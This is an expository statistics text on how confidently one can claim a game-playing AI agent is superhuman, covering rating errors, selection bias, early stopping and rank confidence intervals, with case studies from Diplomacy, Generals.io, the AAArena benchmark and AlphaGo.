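A fair comparison of two players requires separate values of μ and σ for each. The gap in μ and the two values of σ then give the probability that one player is stronger, as with the Diplomacy ratings. This probability is only as reliable as the values of σ. OpenSkill, for instance, has a setting τ that adds a little uncertainty before every game to allow for changes in skill. Setting τ to zero treats skill as fixed, which is right for a frozen agent but probably wrong for a human who is still learning.

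### When the threshold comes after the results

An analyst who has already seen the ratings can often decide who comes first by choosing the minimum number of games. For example, an agent and four humans might all be equally strong. The agent has played so many games that its rating is practically exact, while the humans have played 10, 20, 40 and 80. Each human's rating is as likely to be above the agent's as below it, so the agent has a 1 in 16 chance (about 6%) of coming first. If the list requires 50 games, only one human remains, and the agent's chance rises to 50%.

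The analyst doesn't always need a minimum of 50 games to put the agent first. If only the human with 10 games is ahead of the agent, a minimum of 15 is enough and looks reasonable. An analyst who is free to choose the threshold can put the agent first in half of all such tournaments, even though it is no better than anyone else. This works best for the most active participant, which on a mixed ladder is usually the agent. On Generals.io, a minimum of 500 games would remove everyone in the top ten except the agent.

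People can also disagree in good faith about the minimum number of games. Bakhtin and colleagues required more than two games for their comparison of average scores and at least five for the Elo table. Of the 62 humans, 44 met the first minimum and 39 met the second. Without any minimum, the two Diplodocus agents would have been third and fourth by average score instead of first and second. Two games are far too few to rank someone above the agents, so the cut-off is defensible, but the claim that the agents had the best averages depends on it. Cicero's rank in its online league also depended on the minimum number of games.

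The same problem affects significance tests. At K = 20, the one-sided 95% lower limit of the Generals.io agent's lead is above zero only when the comparison excludes players with fewer than 100 games. Straka and colleagues call their filters retrospective.

It is better to choose the minimum number of games before play begins, based on the precision the claim requires. For example, keeping the human's share of the error to 35 points or less takes about 100 games. If nobody set a minimum beforehand, the analyst can publish the ranking with several different minimums and with none, and report how many humans each one excludes.

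## How sure can one be that first place belongs to the best player?

The best player here is the one with the highest true Elo rating. The player in first place is the best only if it is stronger than every rival, and the strongest rival may have finished below second place. Other definitions of "best" can produce a different winner. In a round robin of 50 card-game agents, Ananda Kumar found that the agent with the most wins ranked eighth by number of opponents beaten.

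Even on a ladder of five players, it is hard to be sure that the top-ranked player is the best. Suppose each has played n games against evenly matched opponents with well-known ratings, so that each rating has a standard error of 347/√n Elo points and the errors are independent.

| Player | Games | Rating | Standard error | Agent's lead | Probability that the agent is stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
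| Agent | 1,000 | 1700 | 11 | – | – |
| Human B | 100 | 1680 | 35 | 20 ± 36 | 71% |
| Human C | 20 | 1660 | 78 | 40 ± 78 | 69% |
| Human D | 100 | 1620 | 35 | 80 ± 36 | 99% |
| Human E | 400 | 1560 | 17 | 140 ± 21 | over 99.9% |

### The probability of being the best

The agent is probably stronger than each human, but it is less likely to be stronger than all four. To find that probability, a computer draws a possible strength for each player from a bell curve centred on the player's rating, with the standard error as its width, and notes who comes out highest. After many thousands of draws, the share won by each player is the probability that this player is the best. The same quantity as a formula is

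probability that A is best = ∫ f(x) × F_B(x) × F_C(x) × F_D(x) × F_E(x) dx

where f(x) is the probability density of A's strength and F_B(x) is the probability that B's strength is below x.

The agent has a 49% chance of being the best player, C 28%, B 22% and D 1%. C is more likely than B to be the best, despite a lower rating, because after only 20 games C's true strength could still be far above that rating.

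Based on the ratings and errors worked out earlier for the 2022 Diplomacy tournament, Diplodocus-High has at least a 61% chance of being stronger than each of the five humans in the top eight, taken individually, but only about a 34% chance of being stronger than all five. Including the rest of the field would lower that chance a little further.

These probabilities depend heavily on the prior. The calculation for the five-player ladder assumes nothing is known about the players beforehand. If ten humans had C's record, the agent would have a 3% chance of being stronger than all of them. On a public ladder with thousands of barely tested accounts, that chance would be close to zero, which is absurd, because most of those accounts belong to ordinary players. A prior with a realistic spread corrects this. With a spread of 100 points instead of 350, Diplodocus-High's chance against the five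 humans rises from 34% to about 54%.

*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) applies the bootstrap to language model leaderboards to estimate a slightly different quantity, the probability that each model would land at each rank if the test were repeated with new tasks. If the test is long enough, a model can be very likely to finish first again without being much better than the next one.

### Beating every rival separately

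A significance test does not require a prior. If researchers name the agent before the games, they can test it against each rival at the 5% level and claim first place only if it passes every test. They need no correction for the number of tests, because if the claim is false, at least one rival is at least as strong as the agent, and the agent passes the test against that rival at most 5% of the time.

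Requiring the agent to pass a test against every rival reduces power. If the agent's rating is practically exact and each of ten close rivals has played enough games for a test with 80% power, the agent passes all ten tests only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). For the agent to pass all ten 80% of the time, each test needs 98% power, which takes about twice as many games from every rival.

A different rule applies when the analyst looks at the table first and then tests whoever came top. Hung and Fithian (2016), in *Rank Verification for Exponential Families*, prove that if the data are balanced, an ordinary two-sided test between the winner and the runner-up is enough to verify first place, however many players there are. Their result covers both a round robin under the Bradley–Terry model and polls. In a 2016 survey of 890 Iowa Republicans, 276 chose Donald Trump and 214 chose Ted Cruz, with eleven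 other options further behind. The two-sided p-value for Trump against Cruz is 0.006, and this one comparison supports the claim that Trump led everybody. The lower end of the 95% interval for his lead over Cruz is also a valid lower bound on his lead over each of the others.

Data on a mixed ladder are seldom balanced, and the shortcut can then fail badly. *Gaussian Rank Verification* (Goldwasser, Fithian and Hooker, 2025) gives an example with five candidates, four of them measured precisely. The fifth is truly the best by a small margin, but its measurement is very noisy, as a strong human's rating would be after seven games. If bad luck pushes the fifth candidate down to fourth place, the test between the winner and the runner-up can give a p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁹, even though the winner is not the best. In this example, a test at the 5% level confirms a false winner at least 34.4% of the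 time.

Their remedy is to compute a p-value for the winner against every rival and keep the largest. For close rivals, each is the two-sided p-value. In the five-player ladder, the agent gets 0.58 against B, 0.61 against C and 0.03 against D, so the result is 0.61, set by third-placed C. For Diplodocus-High and its seven nearest rivals, the result is 0.77. If C's rating stayed at 1660, C would need about 400 games before the agent's 40-point lead became significant. More games by B alone could not make the agent's 20-point lead over B significant, because the agent's own error of 11 points already gives a margin of almost 22.

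### A range of possible ranks

If a ladder can't establish who is first, it can still narrow down the possible ranks. *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-step method for this.

1. Compute the rating gap for every pair of players and divide it by its standard error.
2. Simulate many tournaments that contain only chance error, and record the largest standardised gap in each. The value that 95% of them stay below is the threshold for significance.
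3. For each player, count the rivals who are significantly better and those who are significantly worse. The best possible rank is one more than the number of better rivals. The worst is the number of players minus the number of worse rivals.

With five players and equal errors, the threshold is 2.73 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96, because there are ten pairs to compare. If all five were equally strong, a threshold of 1.96 would produce at least one false difference in about 29% of tournaments.

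Only two of the ten gaps in the example are large enough. The agent leads E by 6.8 standard errors, and B leads E by 3.1.

| Player | Rank by rating | Possible ranks, 95% confidence | Probability of being the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 1 | 1 to 4 | 49% |
| Human B | 2 | 1 to 4 | 22% |
| Human C | 3 | 1 to 5 | 28% |
| Human D | 4 | 1 to 5 | 1% |
| Human E | 5 | 3 to 5 | 0% |

Four of the five players have ranges that start at 1, so any of the four could be the best. D's range is much more cautious than the 1% in the last column because the method guarantees that the five ranges are all correct in at least 95% of tournaments, whatever the true strengths are. An analyst who cares only about the agent's rank can use a threshold of about 2.5, but the agent's range is still 1 to 4. In the Diplomacy tournament, Diplodocus-High's largest lead over anyone else in the top eight is 1.67 standard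 errors, so its range covers at least the first eight places.

Some ranking tables simulate new ratings around the observed ones and report the ranks that each player reaches. *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (Al Mohamad, Goeman and van Zwet, 2018) shows that these ranges are too narrow when the true strengths are close together. The simulation treats the observed gaps as real, so it reproduces the observed order too often. The paper instead uses Tukey's test, a standard way of comparing all pairs at once, which gives the threshold of 2.73 for five players with equal errors.

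Researchers have adopted the pairwise approach for ranking language models. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) extends it to rankings that change with the kind of prompt. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) certifies a model as top k only if the worst rank in its range is k or better. By that rule, the agent and B would qualify for the top four of the small ladder, but no player would for the top three.

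### Why the highest rating is usually too high

A player who comes first has usually been both good and lucky. If all the players are equally strong, the top rating reflects only luck, and the more players there are, the luckier the top one is.

| Equally strong players | Expected excess of the top rating, in standard errors | In Elo points, after 100 games each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 20 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 36 |
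| 10 | 1.54 | 54 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 62 |
| 43 | 2.19 | 77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 88 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 113 |

Luck inflates the top rating less when the players really differ. Suppose 43 players have true strengths with a standard deviation of 100 points, and their ratings have a standard error of 50. The observed ratings then have a standard deviation of √(100² + 50²), or 112 points, and the top one is expected to be 2.19 standard deviations, or 245 points, above the average. On average, a fifth of that gap (50²/112² = 0.2), or 49 points, is due to luck. If all 43 players were equally strong, luck would be expected to add 110 points.

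This selection bias inflates the rating of the apparent best human, and in this respect the comparison is unfair to an agent that researchers named in advance. On average, the agent's rating lead over the top-rated human will be smaller than its lead over the human who is truly the best.

The bias favours the agent when its developers enter several versions and report the best one. If two versions are equally strong and each rating has an error of 35 points, the higher rating is on average 20 points too high. Bakhtin and colleagues entered two versions of Diplodocus with errors of about that size, and the higher-rated one led the second-placed human by 19 points. Testing several versions also makes a false alarm more likely. Ciarrochi (2006), in *revised statistics table*, gives the probability of at least one false alarm in C independent comparisons as 1 − (1 − α)^C, where α is the error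 rate of a single test. By this formula, if ten versions are each no better than a certain human, the probability that at least one tests as significantly better at the 5% level is 40%.

Developers can remove the bias by using one set of games to choose the version and the human rival, then playing a second set and counting only the results of the second.

### Peak ratings and stopping when ahead

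A player's peak rating is also the highest of many noisy ratings. On a ladder with K = 20, a rating fluctuates around the player's true level with a standard deviation of about 42 points, even if the player never improves. Over 1,000 games, the peak will typically be more than 100 points above the true level. Comparing an agent's peak with a human's current rating therefore unfairly favours the agent, and comparing two peaks favours the player with more games, who has had more chances of a lucky run.

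People can also produce a top rating by rigging games. In *Becoming the World's Highest Rated Chess Player* (Shah, 2022), the highest rating a player can reach with k rigged games, given enough cooperating players, grows roughly with the cube root of k, so doubling the gain takes about eight times as many games.

Stopping while the agent is ahead has the same effect as quoting a peak. Suppose an agent plays an equally strong human without draws, and the researchers end the match as soon as the agent leads by one game. They can stop within ten games 75% of the time, and within 100 games 92% of the time. Waiting for a significant lead only delays the stop, because someone who checks after every game and never gives up will eventually find such a lead between equal players.

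Fixing the number of games beforehand prevents this, and Ciarrochi also recommends a stricter threshold of 1% or 0.1%. The alternative is a sequential test. The best known is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald devised during the Second World War.

Wald's test compares two hypotheses, for example that the agent is level with a certain human and that it is 50 points stronger. With a 50-point lead, the agent wins with probability 0.571 instead of 0.5. After each game without draws, the researchers update a running total, which starts at zero:

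- a win adds ln(0.571/0.5) = 0.134
- a loss subtracts 0.154, because ln(0.429/0.5) = −0.154

For error rates of 5% in both directions, the limits are ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and −2.94. The match ends in favour of the 50-point lead when the total reaches 2.94, and in favour of equality when it reaches −2.94. A score of 60 to 40 gives a total of 1.85, so the match continues, while 64 to 36 gives 3.00 and ends it.

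The limits hold no matter how often someone checks the total. The total reaches 2.94 only after a sequence of results that is at least 19 times as probable if one player has a 50-point lead as it is if the players are equal. All the sequences that end this way have a combined probability of at most 1 if the lead exists, so between equal players it is at most 1/19, or about 5%.

If either hypothesis is true, this match lasts about 260 games on average. A match of fixed length needs about 525 games for the same error rates. The sequential test takes longest when the true rating difference is about 25 points, halfway between the two hypotheses, but even then it averages only about 420 games. An individual match can run much longer because the test has no maximum length.

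The test decides between two hypotheses but doesn't give a fair estimate of the rating gap. A match that ends early has usually ended on a lucky run, so its score exaggerates the lead. For example, 23 straight wins are enough to stop the match, and they would imply an infinite gap. To claim first place, the agent must also pass such a test against every serious rival.

### Best of 16 on AAArena

*Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced AAArena, a benchmark in which both selection and early stopping occur. It uses 12 games from a programming competition at Tsinghua University and 1,920 archived programs written by human contestants. An AI agent writes a program to play the game, tests it and revises it. The agent can request 128 small test matches against opponents of its choice and 16 evaluations against the whole pool. The agent's score is the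 highest rating from any of these evaluations or from a free evaluation of the starting program. A run stops as soon as the program ranks first.

The team tested seven combinations of a language model and a coding tool, ran each three times per game and reported the median. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 with Claude Code topped six of the 12 ladders, and none of the seven combinations topped the other six ladders.

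How much the best-of-16 rule can inflate a rating depends on how many games an evaluation includes and how much chance they involve. Yang, Liu and colleagues report neither. In the small matches for one game, *Dorado*, 128 opponent tests produced 256 results, apparently one in each role per test. The pools contain 44 to 323 programs, so if full evaluations also play each program once in each role, they consist of 88 to 646 games.

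Against evenly matched opponents, that many random games would leave an error of 37 points in the smallest pool and 14 in the largest. But a program near the top beats most of its opponents easily, and lopsided games carry less information. If s(1 − s) averages 0.1, the errors rise to 59 and 22 points. The top-ranked of 16 equally strong programs would then be rated about 100 points too high in the smallest pool and 40 in the largest.

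The published ratings allow a rough check. Because the opponents' ratings are fixed, a program's rating depends only on its total score, so each extra win raises it by a definite amount. Three of the ratings on the game *Rollman* are 534, 581 and 637. If these are one win apart, a win adds about 50 points at that level, and the standard error for random games is √(173.7 × 50), or 93 points. The highest of 16 ratings could then be about 165 points too high.

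All these figures are upper estimates. If the games involve no chance, evaluating the same program twice gives the same rating, and this kind of error disappears. Successive programs also differ in strength, so the highest rating partly reflects real progress.

The results also show how large the leads are. A program ranks first when no human program has a higher rating, so the published ranks put limits on the top human program's rating.

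| Game | Opus 5.5 | Top human program | Lead of Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman | 2704 | 2196 to 2236 | 468 to 508 |
| Rollman | 1010 | at most 534 | at least 476 |
| AquaWar | 1553 | at most 1465 | at least 88 |
| MoneCraft | 2387 | 2288 to 2359 | 28 to 99 |
| LostSpace | 2220 | 1980 to 2220 | 0 to 240 |
| SnakeGo | 1861 | 1166 to 1861 | 0 to 695 |

The leads on *Pacman* and *Rollman* are far too large for the best-of-16 rule to explain. On *MoneCraft*, luck could account for the whole lead. *AquaWar* is less clear, but six of the seven combinations topped that ladder with separately written programs, so luck in the evaluations is an unlikely explanation. For *LostSpace* and *SnakeGo*, where only Opus 5.5 came first, the limits are too wide to tell whether luck explains the lead.

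Reporting the median of three runs offers less protection against a lucky first place than it seems to. Suppose a program is slightly weaker than the human leader and has a 5% chance of ranking first by luck in each independent evaluation. A run that keeps the best of 16 evaluations then has a 56% chance of ranking first. The median of three such runs ranks first if at least two of them do, which happens 59% of the time.

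Results vary a great deal between runs. The team describes the same *Pacman* settings for two experiments with another model, GLM-5.3, which chose its own opponents, four at a time, and received detailed replays. It reached a rating of 2097 and fourth place in one experiment, and 2704 and first place in the other. Most of this difference probably comes from the programs the model happened to write, so a single run is weak evidence of how well a model usually does.

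According to the paper's main text, the strongest combination "surpasses human champions in six games". According to its appendix, however, first place doesn't establish that a program beats the human leader in direct games, and the results don't measure strength against unseen opponents because the evaluations also served as feedback. Evaluating each final program once more, with new random seeds and some human programs that the agent had never faced, would remove the selection bias and test both points.

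## What did two months on the Generals.io ladder establish?

Straka and colleagues call their Generals.io agent superhuman, and they base the claim on far more games than the Diplomacy tournament had. The agent came first in every weekly standing for two months and won most of its games against the two strongest humans on the site. Those direct games are good evidence that it is stronger than those two people, but the evidence that it is stronger than everybody else on the ladder is weaker because it changes with the rating method.

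### One program on two accounts

In Generals.io, two players expand across a grid in half-second steps. Each sees only the cells next to their own territory. The agent learned by playing against itself for seven days on four graphics processors, without any human games.

From 8 April to 8 June 2026, one fixed version of the agent played on the public ladder under two names, Average Joe (596 rated games) and L_7d_gae90_30k_ema (551). The second account doubled the rate at which games came in. The humans knew they were playing a bot. The agent had the same view of the board as a human player and made at most one move per half-second step. Straka and colleagues left out 31 games that the two accounts played against each other and games that earlier versions had played as Average Joe.

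Two of the three researchers had built a weaker agent the year before. *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (Straka and Schmid, 2025) reports that it played 4,700 games against humans, four times as many as its successor, and reached the top 25. It won only about 10% of its games against the top five players, which puts it about 380 Elo points below them. All those games showed only that it was very good but not the best. Against Human.exe, until then the strongest bot, it won 54.8% of 529 games. That is a lead of 34 points with a standard error of 15, so even 529 games were barely enough to tell the two apart. The 2026 agent beat its predecessor in 22 of 23 games and lost the other because of a connection failure.

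### First in ten weekly standings

The site publishes its ladder at the end of each week, and one of the agent's accounts was first in all ten standings that overlap the two months. Its lead over the best human account ranged from 2.65 to 20.43 stars, the site's rating points. In the first seven of those weeks, the runner-up was always either shimatetsu or Mithraaaa, a player who also uses the accounts Perihelion and Sinyth.

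A rating carries over from one week to the next, so the agent's ten first places are not independent of each other. Straka and colleagues therefore treat the ten standings as a single record. The site reset its ratings on 3 May, however, so the agent did climb to the top twice. The agent also had two accounts, which gave it two chances to be first each week. L_7d_gae90_30k_ema led the list six times and Average Joe four times, though some humans had several accounts too.

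The stars are conservative ratings, so they favour whoever plays most. They also fall by about one a day once a player has been away for 48 hours, according to the site's *Version History*. A person who takes nine days off loses about seven stars, which is more than the agent's lead in five of the ten weeks.

Straka (2026) writes in *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* that the agent had dropped from first to second place by the time he described the project. He lists the best human at 101 stars and the agent at 118, so the new leader must have been another bot, and the drop doesn't affect the comparison with humans. Arnold (2026) mentions in *Generals bot competition* that the maker of the top entry in a bot contest also had the top-ranked bot on the site.

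### Replaying the whole ladder

The recomputed ladder does not depend on the site's formula. Straka and colleagues merged accounts that their owners had confirmed belonged together, which left 14,616 players in the ladder's 173,776 games. Without the agent and the bots designated beforehand, 14,613 rivals remained. Some of these are probably also bots, which can only make the test harder for the agent.

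They then measured how much the agent's lead depends on luck, using a bootstrap that redraws whole days:

1. Draw 62 days at random from the 62 days of the period, putting each one back. Any given day is missing from about 36% of the draws and appears three or more times in about 8%.
2. Put the games of the drawn days in their original order, with copies of the same game next to each other, and replay online Elo from 1500.
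3. Subtract the highest rating among all the rivals from the agent's rating.

They repeated this 20,000 times for each of three K-factors. The lower limit in the table is the lead that 95% of the resamples exceed.

| K | Agent's lead over the best rival | One-sided 95% lower limit | Resamples in which a rival is level or ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 154 | +66 | 0.3% |
| 20 | 137 | −7 | 6% |
| 40 | 156 | −102 | 25% |

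The third step is the best feature of the design because the strongest rival can be a different person in each resample. The test therefore covers everyone on the ladder, not just the player who happened to finish second.

It also makes the test somewhat too strict. Each resample adds more luck to ratings that already contain some, which raises the highest of thousands of ratings more than it raises the agent's single rating. At K = 20, the two-sided 95% interval runs from −33 to 216, extending 170 points below the observed lead but only 80 above it.

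In other respects the test is too lenient. Straka and colleagues say that it does not account for dependence that lasts longer than a day, such as a player's good week, or for errors in the Elo model. They also chose the period and the analysis after the games were played, which the test does not account for.

### Why similar leads carry different confidence

The three leads are almost equal, but online Elo gets noisier as K rises. At K = 10, 20 and 40, the leads are 3.7, 2.3 and 1.9 times the standard error of the difference between two settled ratings.

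Against one rival named in advance, all three would pass a one-sided test at the 5% level, which requires 1.64. The lead at K = 40 fails because there are so many rivals. Ten straight wins against opponents of one's own rating add 50 points at K = 10 and 200 points at K = 40. With thousands of people on the ladder, somebody is often on such a run, and a resample that includes a person's best day three times makes the run longer.

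The table shows how large a lead the agent would need at each setting. At K = 40, the lower limit is 257 points below the lead. If that distance stayed the same, the agent would need a lead of at least 257 points to pass, which means scoring 81% against the best other player on the ladder. At K = 20 it would need 143 points, or 69%, and at K = 10 it would need 88 points, or 62%. Even a player who was clearly the best could easily fail at K = 40, so failing there is weak evidence against the agent.

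### Does K = 10 favour the agent?

Only K = 10 gives a significant lead over the whole field. Straka and colleagues justify this setting by noting that the world chess federation, FIDE, uses it for established players rated 2400 and above. But FIDE gives newcomers a higher K, and in the recomputation everyone starts as a newcomer at 1500. No one finishes at 2400 or above with any of the three K-factors, so FIDE's rules would have given the agent and nearly everyone else a K higher than 10.

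The choice of K matters because a low K leaves strong players underrated when they have played few games. The table is for a human as strong as the agent, with a true level of 2000, who starts at 1500 and always plays correctly rated opponents whose ratings match the human's current rating. It shows how far below 2000 the human's rating would still be on average.

| Games played | K = 10 | K = 20 | K = 40 |
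|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 299 | 158 | 39 |
| 100 | 158 | 39 | 2 |
| 200 | 39 | 2 | 0 |
| 400 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

After 100 games at K = 10, a human as strong as the agent would still appear 158 points weaker, as much as the agent's whole lead. The agent had played enough games for its rating to reach its level, and so had the next most active player in the top ten, with 403 games, but most rivals had played far fewer. At K = 10, the test could hardly have detected an equally strong person with 80 games. It therefore favours the agent, and 0.3% is too low an estimate of the chance that somebody on the ladder is as good.

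Slow convergence doesn't explain the lead, though. At K = 40, 100 games are enough for any player's rating to reach their level, and the agent still leads by 156 points.

A batch fit of the same games would avoid the trade-off between noise and slow convergence. The agent won about 80% of its 1,147 games, which gives its rating a standard error of about 13 points if the opponents' ratings are well known and the games are independent. A rival who won 75% of 300 games would have a standard error of 23 points. The gap between their ratings would have a standard error of about 26 points, less than half the 59 points under online Elo at K = 20. Straka and colleagues have released the game records, so anyone can run the batch fit.

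### The minimum of 100 games

Straka and colleagues claim more than 95% confidence in five of six settings (the three K-factors and three versions of OpenSkill). The claim covers only the 571 rivals with at least 100 games. Without this minimum, K = 20 fails too, along with K = 40, so at most four settings would pass.

| Minimum number of games | Rivals | One-sided lower limit at K = 20 | Two-sided 95% interval |
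|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14,613 | −6.6 | −33 to 216 |
| 20 | 2,229 | −6.6 | −33 to 216 |
| 50 | 1,055 | −3.9 | −30 to 219 |
| 100 | 571 | +17.0 | −7 to 247 |

Even with a minimum of 100 games, the two-sided interval includes zero, and at K = 40 no minimum helps. Straka and colleagues publish all of these retrospective thresholds, including the ones that failed.

With a minimum of 50 games, the strongest rival in 43% of the resamples is a player with between 50 and 100 games and a good stretch. In a batch fit, there would be reason to distrust that player's rating and raise the minimum to 100. The reason is weaker in online Elo, because at K = 20 a rating after 80 games is hardly noisier than one after 500, and the slow climb from 1500 leaves a strong newcomer underrated.

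A better argument for the filter is that resampling days can greatly exaggerate the form of someone who played on only a few. If a player's 60 games all fell on four days, for example, a resample could draw the best day three times. A minimum number of active days would address this more directly than a minimum number of games. Straka and colleagues tried requiring at least five active days and five opponents, but only in addition to the 100 games, and the limit stayed at +17.0.

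All six settings also use the same games from the same two months, so comparing them shows how sensitive the result is to the method, but the five successes are not separate confirmations.

### What happens to players who stop playing

Straka and colleagues use the OpenSkill ratings to calculate the probability that the agent is stronger than all its rivals at once. For the 571 rivals with at least 100 games, the probability is between 97.7% and 99.3%, depending on how much uncertainty OpenSkill adds before each game. The calculation assumes that a player's skill doesn't change between games, however long the break.

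They then tried a rule for inactivity. After two idle days, a player's uncertainty grows by a third of a star per day, so the displayed rating falls by one star per day, as it does on the site. The agent stayed first, but the probabilities dropped to between 65.4% and 72.2%, and were much lower still with all 14,613 rivals.

An example shows how the drop can happen without the agent losing a game. After 32 days away, a player's uncertainty has grown by 10 stars. Suppose that 15 such players have estimates 20 stars below the agent's, each with a total uncertainty of 10, and that the agent's own level is known exactly. Each then has a 2.3% chance of being stronger than the agent, so the agent's chance of being stronger than all 15 is 0.977¹⁵, or about 71%.

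The rule is a doubtful model of how people's skill changes. It treats a long absence as equally likely to improve a player by 20 stars or set them back by 20, but most people who stop playing a fast game for a month probably get worse. It is unclear from the site's changelog whether inactivity affects the uncertainty or only the displayed stars. Straka and colleagues picked the rule because it brought their recomputed stars closer to the recorded ones, reducing the typical error from 1.69 to 1.36 stars. They report both sets of probabilities without choosing between them. The true probabilities are probably closer to the higher set, but the argument shouldn't rely heavily on a figure that one untested assumption can lower by 30 percentage points.

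### Games against the strongest humans

Head-to-head results can be interpreted without a K-factor or a rule for absent players. Only four people who played the agent at least ten times were rated 100 stars or more in any of those games.

| Opponent | Highest rating | Agent's wins and losses | Agent's score | Elo lead and standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shimatetsu | 109 | 32–18 | 64% | 100 ± 51 |
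| Mithraaaa | 106 | 189–67 | 74% | 180 ± 25 |
| satsukino | 100 | 26–6 | 81% | 255 ± 79 |
| KyIe VaIentine | 100 | 12–9 | 57% | 50 ± 77 |

The first two records include games up to 20 September 2026, and the ratings and the other two records come from the two-month window.

The agent was stronger than Mithraaaa beyond reasonable doubt. It won 189 of their 256 games, 61 more than the 128 expected between equal players, where the standard deviation is 8. Even if games in the same session were so correlated that all 256 were only as informative as 64 independent games, the lead would still be 3.8 standard errors.

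The evidence from games against shimatetsu, who had the highest rating of any frequent opponent, is much weaker. The agent won 32 of 50 games, and the probability of winning at least that many against an equal player is 0.032. The result is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test but not in a two-sided one (p = 0.065). Within the two months, the agent's record was only 25–17, with a one-sided p of about 0.14. It then won seven of eight later games, which brought the one-sided p below 0.05. The same program played those games, so they are good evidence of its strength, but nobody had fixed the length of the series beforehand, and the p-value does not account for that.

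The first version of the paper, from June 2026, reported more favourable results of 27–12 against shimatetsu and 172–58 against Mithraaaa. It pooled them as 199–70, with p < 0.001. This pooled test can't show that the agent beats both people, because p would still be below 0.001 if the agent had lost all 39 games to shimatetsu, making the total 172–97. The October version clearly improves on this by recounting the games from the site's records and reporting the two results separately.

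The agent won 12 of its 21 games against KyIe VaIentine. If the two were equally strong, the agent would do at least that well about a third of the time, so the direct games leave at least one strong human whom the agent has not clearly beaten. KyIe VaIentine may still be the weaker player, because among two dozen frequent opponents, somebody will do better than expected just by luck.

The agent scored 69.6% against the pool of all players rated 100 or more at the time of the game. This corresponds to a lead of 144 points, close to the leads of 137 to 156 in the recomputed ladder. The agreement is reassuring, although the two estimates share many games and the pool consists mostly of the same few people.

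Straka and colleagues also fitted a curve to the results of 1,069 games against humans to estimate how the agent's chance of winning falls as the opponent's rating rises. They estimate a 68% chance against a player rated 109, with an interval from 62% to 74%. The chance would fall to 50% against a player rated 132, far above anyone the agent met. Fitting the curve to only the 488 games against opponents rated 90 or more lowers that 50% point to 123, with an interval from 108 to 217. The lower end of that interval is just below shimatetsu's highest rating, so these games alone do not quite rule out that a human player was as strong as the agent.

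### Which evidence carries the claim?

Most of what the two months established comes from the direct results, which show that the agent is stronger than Mithraaaa and very probably stronger than shimatetsu. If the agent and shimatetsu were equally likely to be the stronger player before they played, the agent's lead of 100 points, with a standard error of 51, gives it about a 97% chance of being stronger. Neither conclusion depends on the choice of rating method.

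The recomputed Elo ratings are the next strongest evidence, because only they compare the agent with the rest of the field without assuming how idle players change. The fairest single figure uses K = 20 and no minimum number of games, and there a rival draws level with the agent in 6% of the resamples. First place is therefore likely, though the evidence falls just short of the usual standard. The OpenSkill probabilities add little because they depend heavily on how idle players are treated. The weekly standings add the least. They show the agent stayed at the top of the site's own list, but that list rewards constant play, which is easy for a program.

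The agent can therefore fairly be called "superhuman" if that means better than the leading humans who were active on this ladder in 2026. It is probably better than every one of its 14,613 rivals, but this has not been proved. The easiest way to strengthen that claim would be to play more games against shimatetsu. If the agent's true lead is 100 points, a match fixed at 95 games has about an 80% chance of giving a significant two-sided result.

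## Can a short match against a top human settle the question?

A short match can show that an agent is stronger than its opponent if the agent wins by a wide margin. It rarely shows how much stronger the agent is, and it gives little evidence of how the agent would do against other humans. It does give researchers more control than a public ladder, because they can choose a leading player, fix the number of games beforehand and pay the player to try hard.

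### The exact binomial test

The bell curve is only a rough guide to matches of five or ten games, but the exact probabilities are easy to count. If two equal players never draw, a 20-game match can go 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways, all equally likely. In 21,700 of these, a player named in advance wins at least 15 games. The one-sided p-value of a 15–5 result is therefore 21,700/1,048,576, or 0.021, and the two-sided value is twice that. In general, for k wins in n games,

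one-sided p = (C(n, k) + C(n, k + 1) + … + C(n, n)) / 2ⁿ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n games the player wins.

The table shows the fewest wins that are significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. The last column shows how large the agent's true lead must be for an 80% chance of passing that test.

| Games | Wins needed, one-sided | Wins needed, two-sided | True lead for 80% power |
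|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | impossible | – |
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 417 |
| 20 | 15 | 15 | 240 |
| 50 | 32 | 33 | 151 |
| 100 | 59 | 61 | 104 |

Even winning all five games of a five-game match gives a two-sided p of 0.06, so no result in a match that short can pass the 5% threshold. The Generals.io agent's 32 wins in 50 games against shimatetsu fall one win short of it. The exact test is slightly stricter than the approximate formulas because wins come in whole numbers. In a ten-game match, 8–2 is not quite enough, so a player needs 9–1, and the actual false-alarm rate is 2% rather than 5%.

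A test of whether two players are equal in strength counts only the games that have a winner, because two equal players have the same chance of winning any such game. Draws are still needed to estimate the rating gap.

### Five games of Go and six of chess

In March 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's top players, by four games to one. If the two were equally strong, all 32 possible sequences of results would be equally likely, and AlphaGo would win at least four games in six of them, so the one-sided p-value is 6/32, or 0.19. The exact 95% confidence interval for AlphaGo's lead runs from −161 to 918 Elo points.

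If every win rate had been equally likely beforehand, AlphaGo's 4–1 win would give it an 89% chance of being the stronger player. But the match was too short to settle the question. A program that wins 90% of its games against an opponent, a lead of about 380 Elo points, still loses at least one game in a five-game match 41% of the time.

Later games settled the question for Go. Around New Year 2017, a stronger version called Master won 60 online games in a row against professionals, which implies a true win rate of at least 94%. In May it beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked human, 3–0. The match alone gives a one-sided p of 0.125, so the 60 online games are much better evidence.

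Google DeepMind (2017) reported that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's next version, won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. A perfect score over 100 games supports a lead of at least 570 points. Even if the 2016 program was 161 points weaker than Lee, the bottom of its interval, Zero would be about 409 points stronger than him. This calculation relies on the Elo model, but it shows how a long match between programs can make up for a short one against a human if the programs differ enough in strength. It does not improve the evidence from the five games in Seoul about the version Lee faced.

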